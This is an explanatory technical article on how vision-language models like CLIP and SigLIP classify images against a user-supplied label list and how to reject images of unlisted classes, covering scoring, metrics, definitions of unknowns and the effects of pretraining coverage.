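# Rejecting unknown classes with vision-language and open-vocabulary models

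## How a vision-language model classifies an image against a list of words

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images paired with text, and it can compare any picture with any piece of writing. The best-known one is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Such a model can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user lists some class names, and the model measures how well each one fits the image and picks the best fit. Because the classes are only words, the user can change them at any time. However, the model picks a name from the list even when none is correct.

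The label list is the finite set of class names that the user supplies. Classes on the list are known and all others are unknown, even if the model was trained on thousands of pictures of them, although researchers also use competing definitions. Rejection means answering "none of the listed classes" instead of choosing a label. An open-set error occurs when the model assigns a known label to an image of an unknown class.

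### Learning from captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both vectors to length one, so only the angle between them matters. Cosine similarity measures this angle. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions.

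Both encoders learn together through contrastive pretraining. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. The training objective rewards high similarity between an image and its own caption and penalises high similarity with the other 32,767 captions. It does the same for each caption across all the images. Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict the words of the caption, but this was slow. Matching images with captions instead made training about four times as efficient, judged by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes.

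The training objective treats every caption in the batch except the image's own as wrong for that image. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) call this assumption noisy and imperfect in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. A batch can easily contain two photos of dogs, and the objective then pushes each photo away from the other's caption, even though that caption describes it quite well.

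Radford and colleagues point out that each CLIP training step amounts to a classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each. The right caption is always among the candidates, so CLIP is never trained to reject an image when none of them match.

### From a label list to an answer

To classify a photo, the software puts each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the photo. The software then computes the cosine similarity between the photo's vector and each sentence's vector, and chooses the class with the highest similarity.

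The class name is placed in a sentence, called a prompt template, because web captions are rarely single words and because single words can be ambiguous. ImageNet has two classes called crane, one a bird and one a machine, and without context "boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3% in ImageNet accuracy from the template "A photo of a {label}." and another 3.5% by averaging the text vectors of 80 templates. Wording still matters in newer models such as SigLIP 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2025. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) tested SigLIP 2 with several wordings of the same 1,000 classes. The original ImageNet names without a template gave 81.1% accuracy, a cleaned-up set of names gave 83.5%, and the cleaned-up names averaged over seven templates gave 85.0%. Wording alone therefore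 changed accuracy by about four points, and a rejection rule that uses the same similarities is likely to be sensitive to wording too.

Many systems also turn the similarities into shares that sum to one, using the softmax function. If the similarity of the photo with label i is s_i, and the temperature is τ, then

share of label i = exp(s_i / τ) / [exp(s_1 / τ) + exp(s_2 / τ) + … ],

where the sum runs over the whole label list. A low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity and hands nearly everything to the leading label, while a high one spreads the shares evenly. CLIP learns its temperature in pretraining, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues stopped it from falling below 0.01 because training became unstable. Temperature never changes which label comes first. It does change how confident the winner looks, which becomes important once someone wants to reject an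 image for low confidence.

Before CLIP, an image classifier's classes were usually fixed in training. Its last layer held one row of weights for each class, learned from labelled images of that class, so adding a class meant collecting more images and training again. Radford and colleagues mention two very large models that were limited to 1,000 and 18,291 classes. CLIP's final step uses the same arithmetic, but its text encoder produces the rows of weights from whatever class names the user types. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that network was trained on.

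In 2013, Scheirer and colleagues observed that almost all vision models relied on a closed-set assumption, that every class encountered in use was also present in training (recounted in Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024, *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*). Real deployments break that assumption, and the model then gives a confident wrong answer. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label images of its training classes correctly and to reject images of any other class as unknown. Those other classes could be anything, so nobody can list them in advance.

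### A wolf on a list of dog, cat and car

The example below uses the labels dog, cat and car, with invented similarities for a photo of a dog and a photo of a wolf.

| Photo | dog | cat | car | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | dog |
| Wolf | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | dog |

The wolf photo fits "dog" less well than the dog photo does, but 0.25 is still the largest score in its row, so the answer is "dog". The procedure picks the highest of three scores, one for each listed class, so it can only return a class on the list. The text encoder could have produced a good vector for "a photo of a wolf", but "wolf" was not on the list.

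Softmax does not help by itself. At a temperature of 0.01, "dog" gets a share above 99.9% for the dog photo and 99.3% for the wolf photo. At 0.07 the shares are 70% and 55%, which separates the two photos, but both are still labeled "dog". Softmax also depends only on the differences between similarities. If all three of the wolf's similarities fell by 0.15, to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, the shares would not change, although the photo would fit nothing on the list.

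A user could add a cut-off on either the raw similarity or the largest softmax share, which is called the concept matching score. A raw cut-off of 0.27 would accept this dog and reject this wolf. It would also reject a dim or badly framed dog photo that scored 0.24, and it would not carry over to another model. These invented numbers are about the right size for one small CLIP model. For that model, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *What Remains OOD?* average similarities of about 0.30 and 0.26 between images and their assigned concepts on two image sets, the second deliberately harder. They also had to set a separate threshold for each of the 37 models they compared, because raw similarities may lie on different scales.

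Wolf and dog are a deliberately hard pair. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) uses the same pair in a test built from unknown classes that resemble the known ones. Such classes are near unknowns. If the list held only vehicles, a wolf would be a far unknown. Far unknowns also cause errors, and the paper gives the example of a tree that CLIP labels as a bird.

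*Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of researchers who adapt a model to monitor certain animal species and leave other species off the list, by oversight or because they fall outside the project. The model may then assign images of the omitted species to the listed ones. If those guesses serve as training labels, as in the methods the paper studies, adaptation strengthens the bias toward the listed names.

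### Models that score each label separately

Zhai and colleagues introduced SigLIP, which replaces the softmax in training with a yes-or-no prediction of whether each image and text belong together. The model multiplies the pair's cosine similarity by a learned scale, adds a learned bias, and applies the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps this objective and combines it with several others.

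Because each label is scored separately, the model can reject all of them. In an invented example with a scale of 100 and a bias of -27, the dog photo scores 95% for "dog" and the wolf photo 12%, so a 50% cut-off would reject the wolf. With a bias of -24, the wolf photo would score 73% and be accepted as a dog. Separate scores preserve how well an image fits a label in absolute terms, which softmax discards, but they do not determine where to separate dogs from wolves.

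Two further points weaken this advantage. First, the sigmoid uses the same scale and bias for every label, so it ranks images in the same order as the raw similarity, which is why Miller and colleagues report only one score for SigLIP. Second, *BiCLIP* (2026), which presents a method for adapting such models to new kinds of images, notes that users typically classify images by applying a softmax over the candidate labels, even though the models were trained with a sigmoid. The softmax again forces a choice among dog, cat and car.

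### Measuring rejection

Most rejection methods give each image a score, higher for images that seem to belong to a known class, and accept the image if its score reaches a threshold. Four measures of how well this works are common in the literature. The counts used to explain them here are invented.

**FPR95** is the share of unknown images wrongly accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so lower is better. For example, if the threshold accepts 95 of 100 known images and 40 of 100 unknown images, FPR95 is 40%.

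**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen known image scores above a randomly chosen unknown one. It needs no threshold, and guessing gives 50%. Suppose three known photos score 0.30, 0.28 and 0.24, and two unknown photos score 0.25 and 0.19. The known photo scores higher in five of the six known-unknown pairs, so AUROC is 83%.

**Precision at 95% recall** is the share of accepted images that are known when the threshold accepts 95% of the known images. In the FPR95 example, the threshold accepts 95 known and 40 unknown images, so precision is 95 out of 135, or 70%. If there were 1,000 unknown images instead of 100 and 40% of them still passed, FPR95 would stay at 40%, but precision would fall to 95 out of 495, or 19%. FPR95 and AUROC don't depend on how common unknown images are, so a system can score well on both even when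 most of the images it accepts are unknown.

**Recall at 95% precision** is the share of known images that a model accepts when its threshold is set so that 95% of accepted images are known. Suppose there are 100 known images, and the threshold has to rise until the model accepts only 38 of them and 2 unknown images. Precision is then 38 out of 40, or 95%, and recall is 38%.

Miller and colleagues apply the last two measures slightly more strictly, counting a known image only if the model also labels it correctly. They ran each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through a CLIP model twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once without the image's own class, so every answer in the second run was an open-set error. The first run gave 31,023 correct answers. With a threshold on the largest softmax share, precision at 95% recall was 46.2%, which means roughly 34,000 open-set errors were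 accepted alongside some 29,500 correct answers. Recall at 95% precision was 3.4%, or about 1,050 correct answers kept. For SigLIP, scored by its sigmoid, the two figures were 52.1% and 2.2%. CLIP's AUROC was 79.7%, which makes its performance look much better than the other two measures do.

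## What counts as unknown when the user writes the label list

All four measures of rejection assume that someone has already sorted the test images into known and unknown. Researchers use at least three criteria for this: whether the class was absent from training, whether it is absent from the label list, and whether the particular model fails to recognise it. These criteria usually gave the same result for older classifiers, but they often give different results for vision-language models, even on ordinary photos.

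### Three definitions tried on four photos

The oldest definition is based on the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the usual version, in which an image is unknown if its class does not overlap with any class in the training data. This was convenient for a supervised classifier because it could only answer with the classes it was trained on.

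This link does not hold for CLIP, because it learned from captions and nobody has a list of every class they mention. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that the old definition no longer fits, because CLIP's knowledge is so broad that its pretraining data have no bearing on whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a given task. They use the label-list definition instead, as Ming and colleagues had already done for OOD detection and Miller and colleagues did for open-set recognition. On their account, vision-language models still make a closed-set assumption, but it now comes from the finite label list rather than a finite training set.

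Luo and colleagues define OOD relative to the model, noting that a model may well recognise a class that is missing from a list. They pair each image with the name of what it shows, and count the concept as recognised if the similarity between the two exceeds a threshold set separately for each model. Otherwise the concept is OOD for that model. To set the threshold, they took 2,000 images from four standard datasets, found each image's highest similarity to any of 553 concept phrases, and used the 1,901st lowest of these values. A new image of the same kind should then exceed the threshold for at least one phrase no more than 5% of the time.

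This standard partly depends on the choice of phrases. Adding phrases can only raise an image's highest similarity, and therefore the threshold, so a concept that passed before may then fail. Passing also does not mean that the correct name would score highest. A wolf photo could exceed the threshold for "wolf" but score higher for "husky".

Some researchers define unknown images by the model's mistakes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call this approach failure detection. An image is in-distribution if the model classifies it correctly and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not, so a dog photo that the model labels "cat" is OOD. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) mentions a version by Averly and Chao that covers both new classes and familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions. Defining unknowns by mistakes suits someone who only wants to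 know whether to trust an answer, but it groups confusion between two listed classes with a missing class, and the two need different fixes.

To compare the three main definitions, suppose the label list is dog, cat, car and Velmo, a fictional scooter brand launched after the model was pretrained. The user has photos of a dog, a wolf, a Velmo and a beetle. The beetle's species often appears in the pretraining images, but always with captions like "look what I found in the garden". The model recognises the names of the dog and the wolf, but not the names of the Velmo or the beetle.

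| Photo | Was the class in training? | Is it on the label list? | Does this model recognise it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | known | known | known |
| Wolf | known | unknown | known |
| Velmo scooter | unknown | known | unknown |
| Beetle | unclear | unknown | unknown |

Only the dog gets the same answer in every column. The beetle has no clear answer in the training column because the training data included pictures of it but not its name, which could not happen with labelled classes.

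The label-list definition is the most useful of the three for someone building a classifier, because the list determines which images have no correct answer. Under this definition, even a model that accepts any word has unknown classes, because the user supplies only some words. The definition does not show whether the model can distinguish images with no correct answer from the rest, so it helps to also consider what the model can recognize.

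### On the list and recognised are separate questions

Crossing the two questions gives four cells, each with its own typical failure.

| | The model recognises the name | The model does not recognise the name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **On the list** | Dog: the model confuses it with another listed class, or the rejection rule turns it away by mistake | Velmo: the model answers "car", or the rule rejects the photo although the right label was available |
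| **Not on the list** | Wolf: the model answers "dog", an open-set error that the label "wolf" could have prevented | Beetle: the model gives some listed label, an open-set error that adding the beetle's name would not prevent |

In the Velmo cell, a user who sees many Velmo photos rejected may wrongly conclude that the threshold is too strict and lower it. The rule will then accept more wolves, and the model still won't associate the name "Velmo" with the scooter. A better repair is to describe the scooter in words the model recognises, or to supply example images. Such cases may not be rare. None of the 37 models that Luo and colleagues tested recognised more than 80% of the image-concept pairs, although the researchers had removed images close to common categories.

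The wolf and the beetle both lead to open-set errors, which look the same in the model's output. The wolf is easier to handle because the text encoder already has a useful vector for it, which the user can add to the list or use to represent what lies outside it. The encoder has no such vector for the beetle, so rejecting it depends on a broader word such as "insect" fitting, or on the photo having low similarity to every label on the list.

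When a model labels a dog photo "cat" although "dog" is on the list, it makes a closed-set error. Miller and colleagues leave these errors out of their main test, which compares correct answers with open-set errors only. In everyday use a model makes both kinds of error, so a threshold tuned on one may not suit the other.

### Cases where the list does not settle the matter

The label-list definition requires someone to judge whether an image belongs to a listed class. Class names leave room for dispute, and the user has to settle the disputes before collecting test images.

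A class is known if the list contains a broader term for it. If the list is animal and car, a wolf is known and "animal" is a correct answer. Test sets have often got this wrong. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, looking for images outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, found that an earlier test set, ImageNet-O, counted "pastry dough" as unknown even though "dough" is one of the 1,000. A photo can also show a known class when its own label is broader than the one on the list. ImageNet's list includes "ice cream" but not "frozen dessert", and a photo filed under "frozen dessert" may well show ice cream.

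They dealt with this by using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to remove every candidate class above or below a listed one in its hierarchy. Because WordNet has gaps, such as not placing cattle under "herbivore", they also removed all classes of living things.

A label list can also cover more in practice than its wording suggests. If the only labels are "dog" and "vehicle", a classifier may end up separating animals from vehicles, which makes it unclear whether a cat is a new class or an unusual member of the "dog" class. The answer depends on whether the user means "dog" to cover only dogs or anything dog-like. If the user means animals in general, "animal" is the clearer label.

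**Synonyms.** A tester who treats "automobile" as an unknown class when the list contains "car" will record correct answers as errors. Synonyms within the list also cause trouble, because softmax divides the shares among all the labels. In the invented example from the previous section, the dog photo gave "dog" a share of 70% at a temperature of 0.07. If the user adds "domestic dog" with the same similarity of 0.30, each label gets 41%, and a 60% cut-off now rejects a photo it used to accept. The user must decide which words name the same class, then either keep one of them or add their shares together.

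A label such as "wheel" or "red" names a part or an attribute, which may not be the main subject of a picture. CLIP compares each label with a single vector for the whole image, so "wheel" may fit a photo of a car fairly well even if the user wanted loose wheels. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found a similar problem in ImageNet's larger collection of about 21,000 classes, which includes the Aqualung, a diver's breathing apparatus. The 1,000-class list includes "scuba diver", and nearly all the images in both classes show a diver wearing an Aqualung. The class names are far apart in WordNet, but no rejection rule could separate these photos. The user has to decide whether a label must name the main subject or can name anything visible.

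When a photo shows a dog beside a bicycle and the list contains "dog" but not "bicycle", an image classifier gives the whole picture one label, so "dog" is correct and the bicycle goes unreported. That is fine for sorting pet photos, but not for a robot that should stop in front of anything it cannot identify. The user must choose between asking whether the image contains a listed class and asking whether it contains anything else. The second question usually requires an object detector, which labels each region separately. For detectors, Miller and colleagues count every object outside the list as unknown, including background objects that the dataset's annotators never labelled.

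Researchers disagree most about whether a known class drawn as a sketch counts as unknown. A new class is a semantic shift, while a known class that looks different because of style, lighting or blur is a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. A system needs to detect semantic shift when it first encounters a bicycle, and covariate shift when it operates at night, where it may know all the classes but perform worse.

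Under the label-list definition, a sketch of a dog is a known image if "dog" is on the list. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that a good model should generalise to such images, and criticises tests that leave them out or count them as OOD. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for large vision-language models, includes covariate shift in its definition of OOD, and Luo and colleagues describe it as mainly testing listed classes that look unusual. "OOD" in a 2026 paper may therefore refer to images that, according to another paper, a model should accept.

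The user has to decide whether an odd-looking dog is still a dog for their purposes, and either choice can be sensible. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues gives medical images as a case where a model should perhaps reject anything that differs from its training data. It also describes a "not-hotdog" detector that assumes realistic photos and ignores sketches.

If the answer is yes, the rejection rule needs checking on such images, because many scores change with an image's appearance. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that detection methods for ImageNet classifiers were more sensitive to covariate shift than to new classes. When they zoomed in on an ostrich photo, the classifier's answer stayed the same, but the photo's rank fell by 38.4% under one detection score and 39.6% under another. These classifiers were not vision-language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

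**No object at all.** A photo of a blank wall, a blurred frame or a close-up of fabric is unknown when the list is dog, cat and car. Ming and colleagues include texture photos among the unknown images in their tests. Adding "wall" or "fabric" to the list would make some of these images known. A user may want to retake an empty photo but send a photo of an unlisted animal to a specialist, and a single "none of the listed classes" answer does not distinguish the two.

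### Near and far unknowns

A wolf is a near unknown if the label list includes "dog" and a far unknown if the list contains only vehicles. The 2025 survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* adds a third category, fine-grained, which would cover a dog breed missing from a list of other dog breeds.

Whether an image is a near unknown depends on the label list. If the user adds "wolf" to dog, cat and car, wolves become known, but coyotes now resemble two listed classes instead of one. Adding names therefore changes which classes are unknown but does not eliminate near unknowns, at least until the list approaches the whole vocabulary, which causes other problems.

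Two classes can also be near in meaning, in appearance, or, like wolf and dog, in both. Aqualung and scuba diver are distant in WordNet, but their pictures look the same, and Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky report a similar overlap between "basin" and "lakeside". A violin and a viola are so alike that human annotators mix them up unless they see them side by side. A test designer who picks near unknowns from a word hierarchy alone will miss some hard pairs and may include some that are impossible to tell apart.

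How good a method appears depends heavily on which unknowns it is tested on. Miyai and colleagues note that the common ImageNet test takes its unknown images from other datasets, whose classes are far from ImageNet's and may be easy to separate. These images often differ in appearance as well as in class. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* finds that methods that mostly detect unusual appearance do well on far unknowns, but their performance drops significantly when the test includes near unknowns and known classes in a new style.

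The dog-and-wolf test by Ming and colleagues is harder. It uses two groups of ImageNet classes with similar meanings, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, and treats one as known and the other as unknown. Miyai and colleagues call this hard OOD detection and say that many studies still rely on the easier test.

### Turning the label-list definition into a test

The two-pass test that Miller and colleagues ran on ImageNet turns existing images into unknowns, and it works for any dataset with careful labels. Let L be the dataset's full class list and Y the set of classes annotated for a given image. The first pass uses L as the label list, and the second uses L with Y removed. If the annotations are correct, the second pass produces only open-set errors.

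The invented dog photo, with similarities of 0.30 for dog, 0.20 for cat and 0.18 for car, shows how this changes the softmax shares.

| | Label list | Answer | Largest softmax share at temperature 0.07 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pass | dog, cat, car | dog (correct) | 70% |
| Second pass | cat, car | cat (open-set error) | 57% |

A rule that rejects any share below 60% handles both passes correctly, accepting "dog" in the first and rejecting "cat" in the second. At a temperature of 0.01, the shares are above 99.9% for "dog" and 88% for "cat", so the same rule would wrongly accept "cat".

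Every image adds one open-set error to the test, but only images that the model classified correctly in the first pass also add an answer that a rule should accept. CLIP's other 18,977 first-pass answers were closed-set errors and belong to neither group. The proportion of unknown images therefore results from the test design, and precision would differ for a user who encounters unknown images less often.

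The method also works for object detectors. Miller and colleagues wanted it there because a detector's false alarm may come from an unlisted object, a badly placed box, confusion between two listed classes or a second box around the same object. Sorting these causes by hand would be difficult. Removing the name of every recorded object makes the cause of each remaining detection clear, although this may make the second list several names shorter.

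The design also prevents a rule from succeeding by detecting that unknown images come from a different camera or website, because the same picture is known in one pass and unknown in the other. A score that ignored the labels would do little better than guessing. Tests that use other datasets for the unknown images do not have this protection. ImageNet-OOD reduces the problem by drawing its 31,807 images in 637 classes from the larger ImageNet collection, but choosing the classes by hand took 20 hours and reviewing the images took another six.

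The two-pass test, however, depends heavily on accurate labels. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that most datasets contain some errors, and say that their approach is unsuitable for weakly labelled ones. If a photo of a dog and a car is labelled only "dog", the second pass may return "car", which is right but counts as an error. If the list contained both "dog" and "animal", removing "dog" would still leave a correct answer in the list.

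The test also covers only some kinds of unknown image. It is demanding for dog photos, because ImageNet has more than 100 breeds and many similar names stay on the list after the correct one is removed. But every image shows a class that the dataset's creators chose to include, so there are no blank walls. There are also few images like the beetle, because a typical ImageNet class has a common name that appears in many captions. A user who expects either kind of image needs to collect them separately.

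### How the related research fields fit together

Several fields study versions of this problem under different names, which can make relevant work hard to find. A 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues organised five of them into one scheme, according to what each field aims to detect, whether there is one known class or several, whether the known images must also be classified, and whether all the data is available at once. Miyai and colleagues revised the scheme for vision-language models and counted the papers at leading conferences and journals that had used such models by June 2024.

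| Field | What it flags | Must it classify the known images? | Papers counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensory anomaly detection | Defects and other visible deviations from normal | No | 6 |
| Novelty detection, or semantic anomaly detection | Images of new classes | No | 2 |
| Open-set recognition | Images of new classes | Yes | 0 |
| OOD detection | Mainly images of new classes | Yes | 13 |
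| Outlier detection | The odd ones out in a given collection | No | 1 |

The zero for open-set recognition does not mean researchers stopped working on the problem. Yang and colleagues' survey had already concluded that open-set recognition and OOD detection address the same task with different conventions. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD researchers took unknown images from other datasets. Open-set recognition also discouraged extra training data.

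Both differences faded with CLIP. Tests such as ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 now use a split within one dataset, and anyone who starts from CLIP necessarily uses extra training data. Miyai and colleagues therefore treat open-set recognition as part of hard OOD detection. Miller and colleagues, writing in the same year, still call their subject open-set recognition, so a search for methods needs to cover both names.

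Novelty detection declined for other reasons. It treats all the known classes as one group, which makes poor use of a model that is good at telling named classes apart. With only one known class, scores on the usual tests have reached about 99%. Miyai and colleagues suggest that harder datasets could revive it, so the small number of papers is due as much to a lack of good tests as to the problem being solved.

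In anomaly detection, the definition of an unknown has not changed, because a scratch on a metal nut is a defect no matter what the model learned in pretraining. The unknowns are limited to damaged versions of a familiar object, so a method can describe them in advance with phrases such as "anomalous metal nut". For OOD detection, Miyai and colleagues rule out hand-written descriptions of the unknown images, even when they would improve a test score, because an image of anything outside the label list could turn up.

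The label-list definition has since spread to models that answer questions about images in full sentences. In absent answer detection, the correct option is missing from a multiple-choice question and the model should decline to choose, much as a classifier should when "wolf" is missing from its list.

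## Checking whether the model learned the labels in pretraining

A label list can contain names that the model cannot match with pictures, like the Velmo scooter in the previous section. Rejection rules use the similarity between an image and each label, and an unlearned label makes those similarities misleading. Pretraining coverage (how often a concept appeared in the training data and how well its captions matched its pictures) gives a rough idea of which labels to distrust. A small test with photos then shows which of those labels the model cannot match.

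### Why every word gets a vector

A text encoder splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary includes single characters, so the encoder can split any string, including misspellings and invented brand names. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers learned in pretraining, and the network combines these embeddings into one vector for the whole sentence. "A photo of a Velmo" therefore produces a vector with the same format and length as "a photo of a dog", and nothing in the vector indicates that "Velmo" was missing from the training captions.

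The encoder produces a vector even for a name the model hasn't learned, and the vector's direction depends on the surrounding words and on what the model learned about the name's fragments from other captions. Suppose the encoder splits "Velmo" into "v" and "elmo" and produces a vector close to those for red puppets. The table shows invented similarities for two photos, with a rule that rejects any image whose highest similarity is below 0.27.

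| Photo | dog | cat | car | Velmo | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Velmo scooter | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.20 | rejected |
| Red plush toy | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.29 | accepted as "Velmo" |

The rule rejects the scooter, a known image, because its label, "Velmo", is badly placed in the embedding space. It accepts the toy, an unknown image, because the toy is close to that same label. Changing the cut-off does not help much. A cut-off of 0.23 accepts the scooter but labels it "car", and one high enough to exclude the toy would also exclude many good dog photos. Softmax with a temperature of 0.01 makes both errors look certain, giving "car" 98% for the scooter and "Velmo" over 99.9% for the toy.

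Real names can mislead a model in a similar way. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, asked two image generators to draw a thorn apple, which is a flowering plant. DALL-E 3 added thorns to the flower, and SD-XL drew an apple with thorns. Both drew the plant correctly when the prompt used its other name, datura. Image generators are only an analogy for classifiers, but a classifier that interpreted "thorn apple" as SD-XL did would accept photos of apples under that label and probably miss the plant.

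### How much caption frequency matters

Early in 2024, two groups tried to measure how coverage affects accuracy. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets and counted how often each one appeared in public pretraining collections. Their main count included a training pair only if the caption contained the concept's words and an automatic tagger found the concept in the image.

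They compared these counts with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models on 17 classification datasets. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of frequency, so each equal gain required several times more data than the last. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 training examples added 8 points of accuracy, gaining another 8 points would take 10,000 examples in total.

Models might be more accurate on common concepts simply because more of their training images resemble the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million most similar images from a collection of 200 million and analysed a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy was substantially lower but still rose with concept frequency. The same relationship held for models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

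More than two-thirds of the concepts are at the low end of this curve, occurring at almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets. The researchers then built Let It Wag!, a test set of about 130,000 images covering 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap seemed smaller for larger models.

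These results describe groups of concepts better than individual ones, because the published trend lines average accuracy over concepts of similar frequency. The counts are also rough for multi-word names. For "night snake", the method counts any caption that contains both words, even if they are unrelated.

Parashar and colleagues matched class names to captions more carefully. They used ChatGPT to list synonyms for each class, searched the captions for all of them, and used a second language model to discard irrelevant matches, such as "tiger shark" or "Tiger Woods" for the class "tiger". They then compared the rarest 20% of classes with the rest, using CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web.

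| Training captions | Test | Common classes | Rarest 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-400M | ImageNet | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| LAION-400M | Average of nine datasets | 65.7% | 52.5% |
| LAION-2B | ImageNet | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| LAION-2B | Average of nine datasets | 68.6% | 58.4% |

A gap of 7 to 13 points is large enough to matter, but most photos from the rare ImageNet classes still got the right label. Some classes did much worse than the average, and OpenAI's CLIP scored below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including the night snake. A low caption count is therefore a reason to test a label, but not enough reason to drop it.

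Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give another reason for caution in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* They found that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet classes depended less on class frequency than that of ordinary supervised classifiers, and that how often CLIP predicted a class was largely uncorrelated with the class's frequency. Their explanation is that a supervised classifier always compares all its classes, so common classes keep competing with rare ones, while a CLIP training batch contains only some classes. When they gave a supervised classifier a small random subset of classes at each training step, its bias toward common classes fell to about the level of a simple CLIP model.

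If the number of images a model assigns to a label doesn't track how often the label appears in the pretraining captions, then the user can't count captions to predict which labels will attract too many unknown images. The user has to run the model on photos to find them. However, the finding covers ImageNet classes and is little evidence about names that never appeared in the captions.

### New combinations of familiar objects

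A user may want a label such as "dog with an accordion", which might not appear in any pretraining caption even if both objects do. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP can handle such combinations. They used two standard datasets of captioned photos, keeping only examples whose objects had each appeared in the model's pretraining data but never all together. The task was retrieval, which means finding the right photo for a caption or the reverse, and a result counted as a success if the correct item ranked in the top ten.

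Performance on new combinations was close to performance on combinations in the pretraining data, especially in photo search. Performance also rose with the average frequency of the objects. Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean, which gives rare objects more influence than the ordinary mean does. If "dog" appears a million times and "accordion" 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary mean is about 500,000. Adding 900 accordion examples would raise the geometric mean as much as adding nine million dog examples.

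For a label list, this suggests checking each object in a phrase separately and worrying most about the rarest. However, the study tested whether the right answer was in the top ten, which is easier than choosing the right label. In the caption-finding task, 89% to 98% of the examples counted as new combinations, largely because photos contain background objects that captions leave out, so some of those combinations may have been in the training images. The study also covered only objects, and the researchers expect that matching attributes to several objects, as in "red car beside a blue bicycle", may be harder to predict. The result doesn't apply to names like "thorn apple", whose meanings don't follow from their words.

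### When the name was never in the captions

A model can fail on a class name absent from its pretraining captions for two reasons. The image encoder may not separate pictures of that class from others, or the text encoder may put the name in the wrong place in the embedding space. *Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training* (Chen, Huang et al., CVPR 2025) introduces a benchmark called LAION-Beyond to find out which. It has 674 classes whose names do not occur in the LAION-400M captions and 324 whose names do, across nine subject areas including animals, food, landmarks and Pokémon. The paper mainly tests models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION.

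To test the image encoder alone, they clustered the image vectors without using any names and measured how well the clusters matched the true classes. They then tested ordinary zero-shot classification, which needs both encoders. Finally, they adjusted only the embeddings of the absent names, using four example images per class, and left both encoders unchanged. The table gives averages over the nine subject areas.

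| Test | Names in the captions | Names absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image vectors cluster by class | 68.2% | 63.1% |
| Zero-shot accuracy | 53.4% | 18.7% |
| Accuracy after adjusting the absent names | 53.4% | 77.7% |

The failure is mostly on the text side. Food is the clearest case, since its images clustered correctly about 81% of the time but the absent names gave only 8.9% accuracy. The last row is the strongest evidence because the image encoder stayed the same, so its vectors must already have contained the information needed to tell these classes apart. A simple classifier trained only on the image vectors matched the name-adjustment method in four of the nine areas.

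The image encoder also causes some of the errors. Clustering scores for animal photos were only about 37% for absent names and 40% for present ones, and adjusting the names raised accuracy on absent animals only to 51.8%. Many of these species look alike, and a better name can't separate photos that the encoder represents similarly.

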